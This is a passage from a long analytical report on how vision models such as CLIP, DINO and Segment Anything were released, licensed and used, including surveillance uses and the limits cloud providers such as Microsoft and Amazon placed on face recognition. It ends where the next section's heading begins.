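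Withholding the data did put the replicators at a disadvantage. According to the *OpenCLIP* project page, a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M reached 72.8 per cent on ImageNet, against 75.5 per cent for OpenAI's in the same test. Both had seen roughly 13 billion examples, counting repeats, so OpenAI's pairs were better for this purpose than LAION's first set. OpenCLIP closed the gap by training on about 32 billion examples, two and a half times as many, from a larger dataset. OpenAI's advantage disappeared when others assembled DataComp-1B, again with CLIP as a filter. A ViT-L/14 trained on 13 billion examples from that dataset reached 79.2 per cent, according to a later table kept by Ecosyste.ms.

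The computing was too expensive for most volunteers. At the faster of the two speeds Beaumont lists, ViT-H/14 needed about 212,000 processor-hours, or nearly 11 days on 824 graphics processors. LAION therefore needed sponsors. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion and had a commercial use for a better CLIP, supplied the machines for two of the September models, and a German supercomputing centre trained the third.

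### The delay from staging

OpenAI withheld ViT-L/14 for 12 months after announcing CLIP, and its final version for 15. No public model of comparable accuracy appeared in that time, so people who needed one had to wait. OpenCLIP released its equivalent 20 months after the announcement, eight months after OpenAI had released ViT-L/14, so the replication was not the reason OpenAI ended the staged release.

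If OpenAI had never released the large models, the delay would probably have been about 20 months. It might have been shorter, since OpenCLIP would have had more reason to hurry. It could also have been longer if OpenAI had released no weights at all, because LAION selected its data with ViT-B/32, one of the two models in the first release. ViT-B/32 was the smallest CLIP vision transformer, but the data LAION selected with it helped outsiders overtake the largest.

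CLIP was more a convenience than a necessity here. Google researchers trained a similar model, ALIGN, on more than a billion image-text pairs, using only simple filtering based on text frequency, and it reached 76.4 per cent on ImageNet. LAION could have tried the same approach with noisier data and more computing power. ALIGN showed that the approach worked, but others couldn't use it in place of CLIP because Google didn't release its weights or data.

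People wanted a substitute partly because of the restriction. Schuhmann and colleagues said they built their dataset because public datasets of this size were lacking. Their work made it possible to train models that OpenAI did not control.

### Inside image generators and multimodal models

The first public version of Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, used the text half of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 to turn written requests into numbers. The generator's files include the weights, which anyone can compare with the original, so this link reaches step 4 of the evidence scale. This was also a deployed use, which CLIP's model card had ruled out. Wortsman notes that the second version switched to an OpenCLIP model.

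Stable Diffusion is the only major use that came soon enough after a stage of CLIP's release for the timing to have mattered. It appeared seven months after ViT-L/14. But its developers also trained it on LAION's image-text pairs, and LAION-5B came out only in March 2022, so releasing ViT-L/14 earlier would probably not have led to Stable Diffusion much sooner.

Models that answer questions about pictures often use CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, passes each picture through OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and a small connecting network converts the output into a form that a language model can process. Google DeepMind's Flamingo (2022) works similarly and cites CLIP, but its developers trained their own pair of networks by CLIP's method instead of using OpenAI's weights.

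### Searching security footage by description

Older video search offers a fixed menu of categories, such as "red car" or "person with a backpack". With CLIP, an operator can search last week's footage for something nobody thought to look for when it was recorded. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that plain-language search makes machine vision much easier to use, and that people may increasingly be able to run such models on their own machines, outside the control of the large AI companies.

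Verkada's *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search* describes how this works in a commercial product. The company's cameras crop close-ups of people and vehicles from their footage. "An open source version of a CLIP" model converts each one into an embedding, which the system stores with a record of which camera took the picture and when. When a customer types a query, the text network converts it into an embedding, and the system compares it with the stored ones. Verkada introduced the search in May 2024. It reports more than 31,000 customer organisations, 800 million new embeddings a day and thousands of searches.

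OpenAI's discouraging test results are a poor guide to a system that crops images before passing them to CLIP. CLIP did badly at noticing a small figure in the corner of a wide scene, but Verkada's software finds the figure first and gives CLIP an image cropped to it. CLIP may still confuse similar descriptions, so a search for a green hat could return a blue one. Such mistakes matter less when a guard looks through the results than when software acts on them.

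Verkada describes using a CLIP-type model in its own running product, which puts the model at step 3. The company doesn't say there whose weights it uses. In its launch announcement, Verkada described a publicly available network with several billion weights. Taken literally, that excludes all of OpenAI's released models, the largest of which has 623 million. OpenCLIP's ViT-G/14, with about 2.5 billion, would fit. But the description comes from marketing material and may be imprecise, and other groups have also published large models of this kind.

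Evidence for other products is weaker. Intel's documentation for a shop security system names a small CLIP model as the default for searches such as "person in a blue shirt", but doesn't show that any shop runs it. Flock, an American company that sells cameras to police, offers plain-language search, but the model behind it is not well documented. Flock Safety's *Product Hub* advertises the feature as FreeForm, and 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* confirms from search data that police used it to look for people at least hundreds of times. One officer searched for a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat", and some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation.

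WIRED reporters reconstructed part of Flock's police software from files exposed through its login pages. According to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, the files revealed the search forms, prompts and intended workflows, but not the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* puts the company's network at about 120,000 cameras, but notes that searching for almost anything in view requires a full video camera, not just a number-plate reader.

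Schneier's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* discusses a report of intelligence officers searching video for two men exchanging a bag, or for someone who has changed clothes several times in a day. CLIP compares a description with one picture at a time, so it could perhaps find the bag exchange but could not by itself follow a person through the day. That would require additional software or a newer model that handles video. A camera system that accepts typed questions therefore does not necessarily use CLIP.

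### Effects of the staging and the model card

OpenAI did not require anyone to apply for access to CLIP, so it could not turn away a surveillance company. The staged release was too short to affect the best-documented surveillance use, Verkada's search, which appeared 28 months after OpenAI released ViT-L/14 and 20 months after OpenCLIP released ViT-H/14. Withholding the training data made it more expensive for others to train their own CLIP, but a camera company could download trained weights from OpenAI or OpenCLIP for free.

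The delay gave researchers time to study smaller models before the large ones came out, and *Evaluating CLIP* appeared five months before the release of ViT-L/14. But OpenAI released ViT-L/14 on the same broad terms, although its own researchers had warned that models like CLIP needed careful study for sensitive uses such as surveillance. If OpenAI waited in order to decide whether stronger models needed stronger limits, it apparently decided they did not. That may have been reasonable, since CLIP compared poorly with specialised face recognition.

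The model card had a clearer influence on what other developers wrote. LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-g/14* repeats OpenAI's statement that the model is a research output. The developers of PLIP, a version of CLIP for pictures of diseased tissue, copied the clause against deployment into their Hugging Face card. Copying a warning is easy, and a clause about untested categories may help a hospital deciding whether to trust a model. The cards may also have deterred some companies, though this would not be visible in public records. Verkada published an engineering article about using CLIP for security cameras, a use that OpenAI had called permanently out of scope.

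## DINO and Segment Anything under changing licences

Meta's DINO models learn from pictures without the captions used to train CLIP, and its Segment Anything models (SAM) outline whatever object a user points to. Meta released most of the early versions under a permissive licence, then in 2025 added a ban on military uses to the licences of the newest ones. OpenAI had put its limits on CLIP in a model card, which is not binding, so Meta's licences are a better test of whether written terms affect who uses a vision model.

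### How DINO learns without labels

DINO, first published in 2021, trains two copies of the same network, called the student and the teacher. The program cuts several crops from a photograph, some large and some small, and varies their colours. The teacher processes only the large crops, while the student processes all of them. Each network turns a crop into a list of probabilities over thousands of categories, which have no names and mean nothing at first. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities *s* for one crop come closer to the teacher's probabilities *t* for another crop of the same photograph:

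loss = −Σₖ *t*ₖ ln *s*ₖ

Suppose there were only three categories and the teacher gave them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the student's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.84, and it falls to 0.66 if training moves them to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. A small crop may show only a dog's ear while the large one shows the whole dog, so the student has to learn which parts belong to which kinds of object.

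The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. In the original version, each step at the start of training keeps 99.6 per cent of the teacher's old weights and adds 0.4 per cent of the student's. The two networks' outputs could match perfectly if both produced the same output for every picture, which would be useless. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs, which stops any one category from dominating, and by sharpening the teacher's probabilities, which stops them from spreading evenly over all categories.

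DINOv2 added a second task, in which the student sees a picture with some patches hidden and predicts the teacher's output for those patches. That idea came from iBOT, a method that outside researchers had built on the first DINO. In *Evaluating the fairness of computer vision models* (2023), Meta credits iBOT's open release with helping it make DINOv2.

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach up to a network with 7 billion weights, then used it as the teacher for smaller ones. According to a copy of the model card on AlphaNeural, the main training set contains 1,689 million pictures, which Meta selected from 17 billion in public Instagram posts. Meta trained a separate version on 493 million satellite images, each covering a square about 300 metres across. None of the training images needed labels, which makes the method attractive for satellite and medical images,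 where labelling requires an expert.

### How Segment Anything outlines an object

Segmentation means deciding which pixels belong to an object. In SAM, a large network converts the picture into an embedding. A small network converts the user's click or box into numbers, and another combines these with the embedding to produce an outline. The large network runs only once per picture, so each further click takes a fraction of a second. A click on a shirt could refer to the shirt or to the person wearing it, so the first SAM can offer three outlines and estimate how good each one is.

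SAM 2 extended Segment Anything to video. SAM 3 also accepts a short phrase, such as "yellow bus", and outlines every matching object. Meta reports on its *SAM 3.1* page that this latest version runs about seven times faster when tracking 128 objects at once on a single high-end graphics processor. The extra speed would be as useful to a biologist tracking cells as to a company monitoring a car park.

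### Meta's licences from 2021 to 2025

| Date | Model | Terms for the weights | Gated download? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | DINO | Apache 2.0 | No |
| 5 April 2023 | SAM | Apache 2.0 | No |
| 17 April 2023 | DINOv2 | Non-commercial Creative Commons licence | No |
| 31 August 2023 | DINOv2 | Apache 2.0 | No |
| July 2024 | SAM 2 | Apache 2.0 | No |
| August 2025 | DINOv3 | DINOv3 License, with a military clause | Yes |
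| November 2025 | SAM 3 | SAM License, with the same clause | Yes |

Meta (2023) announced that it was "open-sourcing" DINOv2, although the licence ruled out commercial use. It later called this version a research preview, published while it worked towards a more permissive licence. Meta released the first Segment Anything Model (SAM) under Apache 2.0 but offered the training images and masks only for research.

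Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) bars use for "activities subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations", the American export rules for military goods and services. It also bars "end uses prohibited by Trade Controls, including those related to military or warfare purposes", and then lists nuclear industries, espionage, and guns or illegal weapons. Meta's *SAM License* (2025) uses the same words.

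The clause can be read in at least two ways. It may forbid all military use, or its military examples may only illustrate what trade controls already prohibit. Under the second, narrower reading, an army not restricted by those controls could use DINOv3 to sort photographs of its own lorries for repair. To be safe, a company's lawyers will probably assume the broader reading, but an army that wants to use the model has good reason to prefer the narrower one.

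Neither licence mentions surveillance, policing or face recognition. Users must obey privacy law, but a police force may run DINOv3 on street cameras wherever the law allows it. The ban is much narrower than OpenAI's statement that surveillance was always out of scope for CLIP.

If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. The California courts have exclusive jurisdiction. The licences set no fines and give Meta no right to inspect a user's computers. Meta could presumably sue anyone who kept using the model, though it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

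The terms also do not bind Meta, which can use its own models for military work or give a partner separate permission to do so. In May 2025 it announced that it was working with Anduril on headsets for American soldiers. Whether the headsets use DINO or SAM is not public.

### Downloads before and after the changes

Meta changed the licence terms while keeping the models similar in purpose, which created a natural experiment, a comparison that no researcher arranged. The first change, to DINOv2, seems well suited to this comparison because the weights stayed the same, but the record before the change is very short. The commit history of Hugging Face's *dinov2-base* starts in July 2023, about six weeks before the new licence, and the page at first wrongly listed Apache 2.0. Hugging Face staff corrected this on 1 August, and nielsr (2023), in *Update license*, restored Apache 2.0 on 6 September,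 after Meta's announcement. Visitors therefore saw the non-commercial label for only 36 days.

By about late 2024, the four sizes of DINOv2 in Hugging Face's *Dinov2* collection were being downloaded 11.3 million times a month. More software included the model by then, so the growth in downloads does not show how much the licence change mattered. Volunteers had added DINOv2 to a popular library of vision backbones while the non-commercial terms still applied, which suggests that those terms did little to hinder research use.

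Roboflow's object detector, *RF-DETR*, runs on a DINOv2 backbone, and Microsoft offers the model to cloud customers through its *Facebook-DinoV2-Image-Embeddings-ViT-Base* page. Both companies would have had difficulty doing this under a non-commercial licence, though they might have negotiated separate terms or chosen another backbone. The licence change was meant to allow this kind of commercial use, and both uses came after it.

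For DINOv3, the comparison is between two models. The figures below are monthly downloads from Hugging Face.

| Size | DINOv2, about late 2024 | DINOv3, weeks after release | DINOv3, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,270,000 | 99,200 | – |
| Base | 9,190,000 | 107,000 | 194,000 |
| Large | 738,000 | 502,000 | 483,000 |
| Largest | 116,000 | 27,900 | 25,200 |

Hugging Face counted about 1.04 million downloads across eleven of DINOv3's twelve variants in that first period, less than a tenth of DINOv2's total. The gap varies widely by model size. In early 2026, the base DINOv2 had 47 times as many downloads as its successor, while the large one had only 1.5 times as many. The licence and the gate apply equally to every size, so they alone don't explain this variation. An automated system or a popular program that fetches the base DINOv2 by default could account for most of the difference.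 Undated figures from the search company Mixpeek put the two large models even closer, at 799,000 and 700,000.

A permissive licence doesn't guarantee popularity either. A later variant of the base DINOv2, trained with extra "register" inputs to clean up its features, had 142,226 downloads in a month around August 2026, according to Hugging Face. That is fewer than the base DINOv3 had at the start of the year.

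Other differences between the models make it hard to isolate the effect of the terms. DINOv2 had been out for well over a year when its downloads were counted, long enough for tutorials and products to depend on it. DINOv3 is better, but The Decoder's *Meta makes its state of the art DINOv3 image analysis model available* notes that the improvement was smaller than the step from the first DINO to DINOv2, so existing users had less reason to switch. Launch publicity, by contrast, pushes early downloads up. Meta also introduced the new licence and the gate together, so even a clear drop in downloads would not show which one caused it.

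The download counts also exclude use of shared copies, such as the large DINOv2 model that the University of Massachusetts has kept on its Unity computing cluster since January 2025. Requiring approval probably makes such copies more common, because one approved person can share the model with colleagues, who then don't need to apply. The counts are therefore consistent with the requirement deterring few users or none, and provide little evidence that it deterred many.

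### Forests, tissue samples and security cameras

Environmental mapping is among the most clearly documented uses. Meta's *Mapping the World's Forests with Greater Precision* reports that in March 2026 the company and the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, released worldwide maps of tree height and the DINO-based model that produced them. This is documented use, step 3 of the evidence scale, although Meta took part in the project. Meta had earlier reported that the average error in tree height for a region of Kenya fell from 4.1 metres with DINOv2 to 1.2 metres with DINOv3.

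BetaEarth, a model on Hugging Face trained on Google's numerical summaries of satellite data, keeps a DINOv3 backbone frozen and adds 2.1 million weights of its own. In farming, Williams, MacFarlane and Britten used SAM in 2023 to outline potato leaves without any extra training images. A network trained on a small set of labelled plants was more accurate, but SAM saved the work of labelling them.

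MedSAM's developers built it by fine-tuning the weights of Meta's first SAM on more than 1.5 million pairs of medical images and outlines. Meta also publishes some medical weights itself, on stricter terms. According to a copy of Meta's instructions, it provides a DINO backbone for chest X-rays only on request and for non-commercial research.

The best-known pathology models, UNI from a Harvard-affiliated group and Virchow from the company Paige, used the training method of Meta's DINOv2 rather than its weights, which had been learned from web photographs. UNI was trained on more than 100 million small microscope images of tissue from about 100,000 slides, and Virchow on images from about 1.5 million slides. Counting these models as copies of DINOv2 would exaggerate how much its weights mattered.

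A licence on weights cannot stop anyone from reusing a published method. The DINOv3 License also covers Meta's training code, so a laboratory that runs that code has to accept the terms, but one that writes its own code from the paper normally does not, unless a patent covers the method. An army with enough satellite images and computers could train its own model this way without accepting Meta's terms, but it would lose the saving that makes released weights attractive.

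Meta has also publicised the use of both families at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, and its *Reimagining Independence* describes assistive robots at the University of Pittsburgh. These are named users, at step 3, but a company chooses such examples because they reflect well on it, so they are weak evidence of the overall mix of uses.

There is less evidence of use in surveillance. One derivative of RF-DETR on Hugging Face looks for smoke and fire in surveillance video, and starts its training from the unchanged pretrained weights. It therefore descends from DINOv2 through RF-DETR, a commercial detector, and both of those models have permissive licences. Another developer, Kornia, has converted a small DINOv3 model for live cameras. It processed 15 frames a second and rated the similarity of two views of the same place at about 0.96, compared with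 0.11 or less for unrelated scenes. A drone could use that ability to recognise terrain, but there is no evidence that one does. Both projects are at step 2, and neither model family has a publicly documented link to a particular weapon.

Armies could use SAM without installing it in a weapon. Someone could use it to outline tanks in thousands of pictures, then train a YOLO detector on the results. The detector would contain none of Meta's weights, so an examiner who recovered it from a drone would find no trace of SAM. In *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, landrock0720 planned to prepare YOLO training data this way for civilian use, with pictures of industrial materials. Chinese research on military targets was short of labelled pictures, so labelling them may be SAM's most valuable military use, and it would be among the hardest to detect.

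### Who the gate turns away

Anyone who wants SAM 3 from Meta's own page has to share contact information and wait for approval. At least five applicants have publicly asked Meta to reconsider a refusal. Besides landrock0720, they include VSVedeneev, who wanted to outline the spokes and rims of car wheels (*Request to Reconsider Rejected Access for Automotive Wheel Segmentation Research*), and liangzi001, a developer in China who makes 3D characters and props. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, liangzi001 wrote that the refusal came "without a stated reason".

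The other two applicants work on robots and listed Chinese universities as their affiliations. In *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, clusternlh wanted to track robot arms in generated videos for a competition. hallowheart, who wrote *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, is at the Harbin Institute of Technology. Some researchers there helped build the YOLO detector for tanks and soldiers described earlier. A reviewer who knew that might reasonably hesitate, even though hallowheart described non-commercial work on robots. Meta may equally have refused for an unrelated reason, such as an incomplete form.

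Five complaints are not enough to work out how often requests are refused, and people who were turned away for good reason are less likely to complain in public. The posts do show that the gate has stopped some people from getting the files directly, which a licence alone cannot do. They also show that reviewers have little information for judging requests, since three of the five people promised not to use the model for military purposes and a weapons developer could make the same promise.

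Applicants who are refused access can look for a copy elsewhere. The *SAM 3 (Segment Anything with Concepts) checkpoint (mirror)* on Hugging Face offers the weights from an account other than Meta's and repeats the military clause. Meta's licence allows approved users to share the files with people Meta has not checked, as long as they include the licence terms.

### Arguments over use-based licences

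Supporters of use-based licences can point out that Meta's ban gives it a legal basis to act and extends to derivatives, so a company that sells a fine-tuned DINOv3 must pass the ban on to its customers. The mirror of SAM 3 and a converted copy of DINOv3 on Hugging Face both keep the clause. This is a better record than that of the face recognition models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, but these copies are easy to find because their developers labelled them carefully, so they may not be typical.

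BetaEarth's users can still miss DINOv3's ban on military use. Its developer licensed the added layers under Creative Commons terms that allow commercial and military use, but the DINOv3 License still covers the backbone, which the program downloads separately. It is debatable whether the added layers count as a derivative and so should also carry Meta's terms.

Companies that check their software for licence problems will probably notice the ban. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue used for such checks, lists the SAM License as "Proprietary Free", separately from permissive licences such as Apache 2.0. A defence contractor with a compliance department may then choose another model.

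DINOv3's terms could also make later use easier to trace. Anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must display "Built with DINOv3" on a website, in the product or in its documentation, and investigators can search for that phrase. The requirement does not apply to an army that does not distribute its model, so a search would mainly find the users who cause least concern.

Meta has little information with which to enforce the licences. Under both, it "does not process any information nor provide any service" in connection with a user's work. It can read an applicant's form but cannot see what happens on the applicant's computer, and there is no publicly known case of Meta ending a licence over military use of these models. The threat of having to delete the files may worry a company in California, but it means much less to a foreign army that has no business with Meta and would never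 appear before a California court.

Meanwhile, the terms take up lawful users' time. In the forum post *Is DINOv3 allowed to use?*, an entrant in a data science competition asked whether the custom licence and the sign-up made DINOv3 ineligible, a question that DINOv2's Apache licence did not raise. One post is weak evidence of how many people gave up, but it shows that the terms burden people who read licences, including those whose work Meta does not want to prevent.

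The older models limit what any ban on the new ones can achieve. Apache 2.0 grants permanent rights, so an army can go on using DINOv2, SAM and SAM 2 without breaking Meta's terms. It can also get part of SAM 3's new ability by pairing the first SAM with a text-driven object detector, as developers have done since 2023. The military clause therefore denies an army, at most, the improvement from one generation to the next. That improvement was large on the Kenyan forests, and a military analyst who measures objects in satellite images might want something similar, but the clause makes almost no difference for tasks that DINOv2 already does well enough.

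## Face recognition sold only as a hosted service

A company that sells face recognition only as a hosted service can monitor its customers and cut them off, which Meta cannot do with DINOv3. Google, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited their sales of face recognition between 2018 and 2022. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit.

### Four companies' limits

Google said in a 2018 post that its cloud division had chosen not to offer general-purpose face recognition through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests) "before working through important technology and policy questions". The post, which was mainly about screening for diabetic eye disease in Thailand, gave no date for settling those questions.

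The other three companies announced limits in June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd. On 8 June, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress in a letter that IBM had ended its general-purpose face recognition and analysis software. *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints the letter. Krishna also opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). But IBM would still support existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

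Two days later Amazon halted police use of Rekognition, its hosted image-analysis service, for one year. Michigan Public (2020) reported that Amazon hoped this would give Congress time to pass a law. Axios' *Amazon to halt police use of its facial recognition technology* (2020) quotes the campaign group Fight for the Future, which called the pause "nothing more than a public relations stunt". Congress had still not passed a law by 18 May 2021, when Amazon extended the halt indefinitely. The ACLU (2021) welcomed the extension, pointing out that the threats from police use had not changed.

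Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June 2020 that the company had not been selling its face recognition to law enforcement and would not until there was a national law. In 2022 Microsoft required all customers to get approval.

### How a provider vets customers and cuts them off

Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* set out the approval scheme, which it calls Limited Access. From 21 June 2022, new customers had to apply and describe their intended use. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to get approval or lose access. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022), a service notice from the following month, says that in the Face API the rule covers only two functions, Verify and Identify, and applies in Microsoft's "public clouds". Verify checks whether two photographs show the same person, and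 Identify searches a stored group of people for a match. Finding a face in a picture without saying whose it is still needed no approval.

Only customers who dealt directly with Microsoft's accounts team could apply for access, according to InnovationAus' *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI*. Acceptable purposes included detecting duplicate or blocked users and personalising shared devices. This vetting is more demanding than Meta's download form for SAM 3, because an accounts team already knows something about the customer, but it still relies partly on what the applicant says.

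A hosted service also gives the provider a chance to notice when a customer's behaviour does not match the application. If the provider only lets a customer compare two photographs at a time, searching 10 million photographs for one face would require 10 million requests. That would take eleven and a half days at ten requests a second, and the requests would appear on the bill. Someone with downloaded weights and stored embeddings can do the same search in seconds without the developer knowing. But the provider of a hosted service still cannot tell from request counts whose faces a customer is comparing or why. A bank checking new accounts and a police force checking suspects could produce similar numbers.

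When a provider closes an account, the customer loses access to the model but normally still has its original photographs, which it can run through another company's network or an open one. The customer has to compute new embeddings, because those from different networks can't be compared with each other. At 100 photographs a second, a collection of 10 million would take about 28 hours. Choosing a supplier, testing its accuracy and signing a contract would probably take much longer.

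Microsoft also used its control to take functions away from every customer at once, retiring those that were supposed to infer emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. Its reasons included the risk of discrimination and disagreement over what "emotions" are. No developer of a downloadable model can withdraw functions this way, as the continued use of networks trained on MS-Celeb-1M shows. However, Microsoft kept using the functions in products such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people, and its former customers could get age and gender estimates from free software.

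### What a provider can see on rented servers

Cloud companies sell finished services such as face recognition, and they also rent out plain storage and computers. A government can install its own face recognition software on a rented computer, perhaps built on an open model such as ArcFace. The provider then has much less information about how face recognition is being used than it would if it sold the finished service.

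| Where the customer runs face recognition | What the provider's records can show | What the customer loses if the provider cuts it off |
|---|---|---|
| On the provider's face recognition service | Which functions the customer used, when and how often | The model and the computers it runs on |
| On rented servers, with the customer's own software | How much storage, computing and data traffic the customer used | The computers, but not other copies of the software |
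| On the customer's own servers | Nothing about use | Possibly support and updates |

A provider could learn more about the middle case by opening the customer's files, unless the customer has encrypted them with its own keys. But few banks, hospitals or governments would rent servers from a company that did this freely. In a May 2025 statement about its work for Israel's defence ministry, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged another gap. It could not see software on customers' own servers and devices, or inside the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. It added that armies typically use their own software, or a defence supplier's, for surveillance and operations.

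Microsoft had by then carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to investigate further. They interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms of service. Less than three months later, journalists reported that Microsoft's servers hosted a large surveillance system.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The case concerns recorded phone calls rather than faces, but it is a well-documented example of a cloud company cutting off service to part of an army. The same controls apply to a government that runs face recognition on rented servers.

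On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. According to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a republished *Guardian* article, the archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre. People in the unit described the project's ambition as "a million calls an hour". The project began after a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

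Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling on 15 August to investigate. On 25 September, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, had therefore disabled specific subscriptions, including some storage and AI services.

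The investigators looked only at Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, not at what the ministry had stored. Smith acknowledged that *The Guardian*'s sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. Microsoft had the contract, the billing data and the power to end the service, but it acted only after people with inside knowledge spoke to reporters. Employees and investors were also pressing the company over its military work, so it may not have acted on the evidence alone.

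Critics quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025) objected that the cut-off affected a small subset of services for one unit and left most of the military contract in place. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), confirms that the company still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation.

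Microsoft also acted late. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, about six weeks before Microsoft told Israeli officials that the unit had broken its terms. If all 8,000 terabytes left in one week, the transfer averaged about 13 gigabytes a second. Microsoft could have seen a transfer that large in its network records without opening any files, but it has not said whether anyone noticed.

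Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that the unit planned to use Amazon Web Services instead. CBS News attributed the same claim to *The Guardian*, and Microsoft's final summary relies on "public reporting", so neither independently confirms it. Amazon and the Israeli military did not respond to *The Guardian*'s questions. The unit did not need another cloud company just to store the recordings, since 8,000 terabytes fit on 400 hard disks of 20 terabytes each. Playing back and analysing millions of calls a day is harder, and Azure's computing power was part of its appeal.

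At least some material seems to have remained with Microsoft. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reports on the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, gave the FBI six recordings of phone calls. According to a document from a Shin Bet representative, Israeli authorities have been unable to access the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft blocked them. Earlier reports said that Unit 8200 expected to lose access and made extra backups. Perhaps the backups missed these files, or the Shin Bet kept them in a separate account.

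If the document is accurate, the cut-off had a real effect, but one that had little to do with preventing mass surveillance. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to stop the authentication of the recordings, and no ruling had been reported by mid-October 2026. A provider that disables an account can also block files that a court needs, and it may not know the files are there if it has promised not to look at what the account contains.

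Microsoft's follow-up measures are mostly meant to give it information earlier. They include closer review of national security contracts before signing, periodic checks when circumstances change, and an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. The company is also reviewing how it handles security clearances in some countries, presumably because cleared employees may know things they cannot tell their managers. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* notes that the final report does not mention staff departures at Microsoft Israel, and that nobody examined the data itself. Better vetting may prevent another such contract, but it will not show Microsoft what existing customers have stored.

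### What police did after the halts

Of the four limits, only Amazon's halt clearly took a working service away from police. Google had not offered such a service, Microsoft said it had not been selling to police, and IBM continued to support its existing clients. Rekognition's best-known police user, the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, stopped using it in June 2020, which is direct evidence of an effect, but only at one office.

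It is hard to say how many others there were. Earlier in 2020 Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, told the television programme *Frontline* that he did not think the company knew how many police departments used its face recognition. Hosting a service lets a company track its users if it chooses to. Amazon had accounts and bills for all its customers, but apparently had not sorted them by police use of face recognition.

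Amazon's halt also exempted groups that fight child abuse and human trafficking from the start, and some of these groups supply tools to investigators. In January 2024 FedScoop, which covers US government technology, reported that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition at the "initiation" stage. The listing described searching images and video for things such as weapons and nudity. The listing did not mention comparing faces, and Amazon describes its halt as covering face comparison by police in criminal investigations. The project may have complied with the halt, but many people who read in 2020 that Amazon had stopped police use of Rekognition would not have expected it.

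IBM's promise was also narrow, because it covered only "general-purpose" face recognition software. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics platform, which was to include face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that the system could not take in video and was not for mass surveillance. A system built for one customer is arguably not general-purpose, but police who used it to identify a suspect from a photograph would still be using face recognition from IBM.

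Specialist suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI sold face recognition to police both before and after June 2020, so a force considering Rekognition could buy from one of them instead. There is no good public count of forces that switched, postponed a purchase or gave up. The halts may have made some police chiefs and city councils more cautious, even where Amazon had no customer to lose. They may just as well have left more business for less scrupulous companies. The evidence does not show which effect was larger.

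### Company refusals compared with legal bans

Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described Microsoft's action against Unit 8200 as a "kill switch" and argued that governments' dependence on technology companies gives those companies practical power over surveillance. That power is limited, because each company can cut off only its own services. Amazon's refusal to sell face recognition to police covered only one function of one product. It did not apply to data storage for an army, and Amazon was the reported destination for surveillance data that Microsoft would not host.

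A legal ban can apply to every supplier's software. San Francisco prohibited its city departments from using face recognition in 2019, so its police could not replace Amazon's software with NEC's or with a free copy of ArcFace. Amazon's halt applied to police everywhere that used Rekognition, but to no other software. A 2020 bill in Congress would have limited federal officers' use of face recognition and banned its use with police body cameras, regardless of the supplier.

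Police can sometimes get around a city's ban on face recognition. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, which also restricts the technology, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A company's refusal to supply police has a similar weakness, because it does not bind competitors. A city can discipline officers who break its rules and a court can exclude evidence, but a company can only stop serving a customer, which may already have another supplier. A refusal is therefore most useful when few others can provide the same thing or the law stops the customer from going to them. In most of the United States in 2020, many suppliers offered face recognition and no law stopped police from using them.

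## How frontier open-weight models compare with vision backbones

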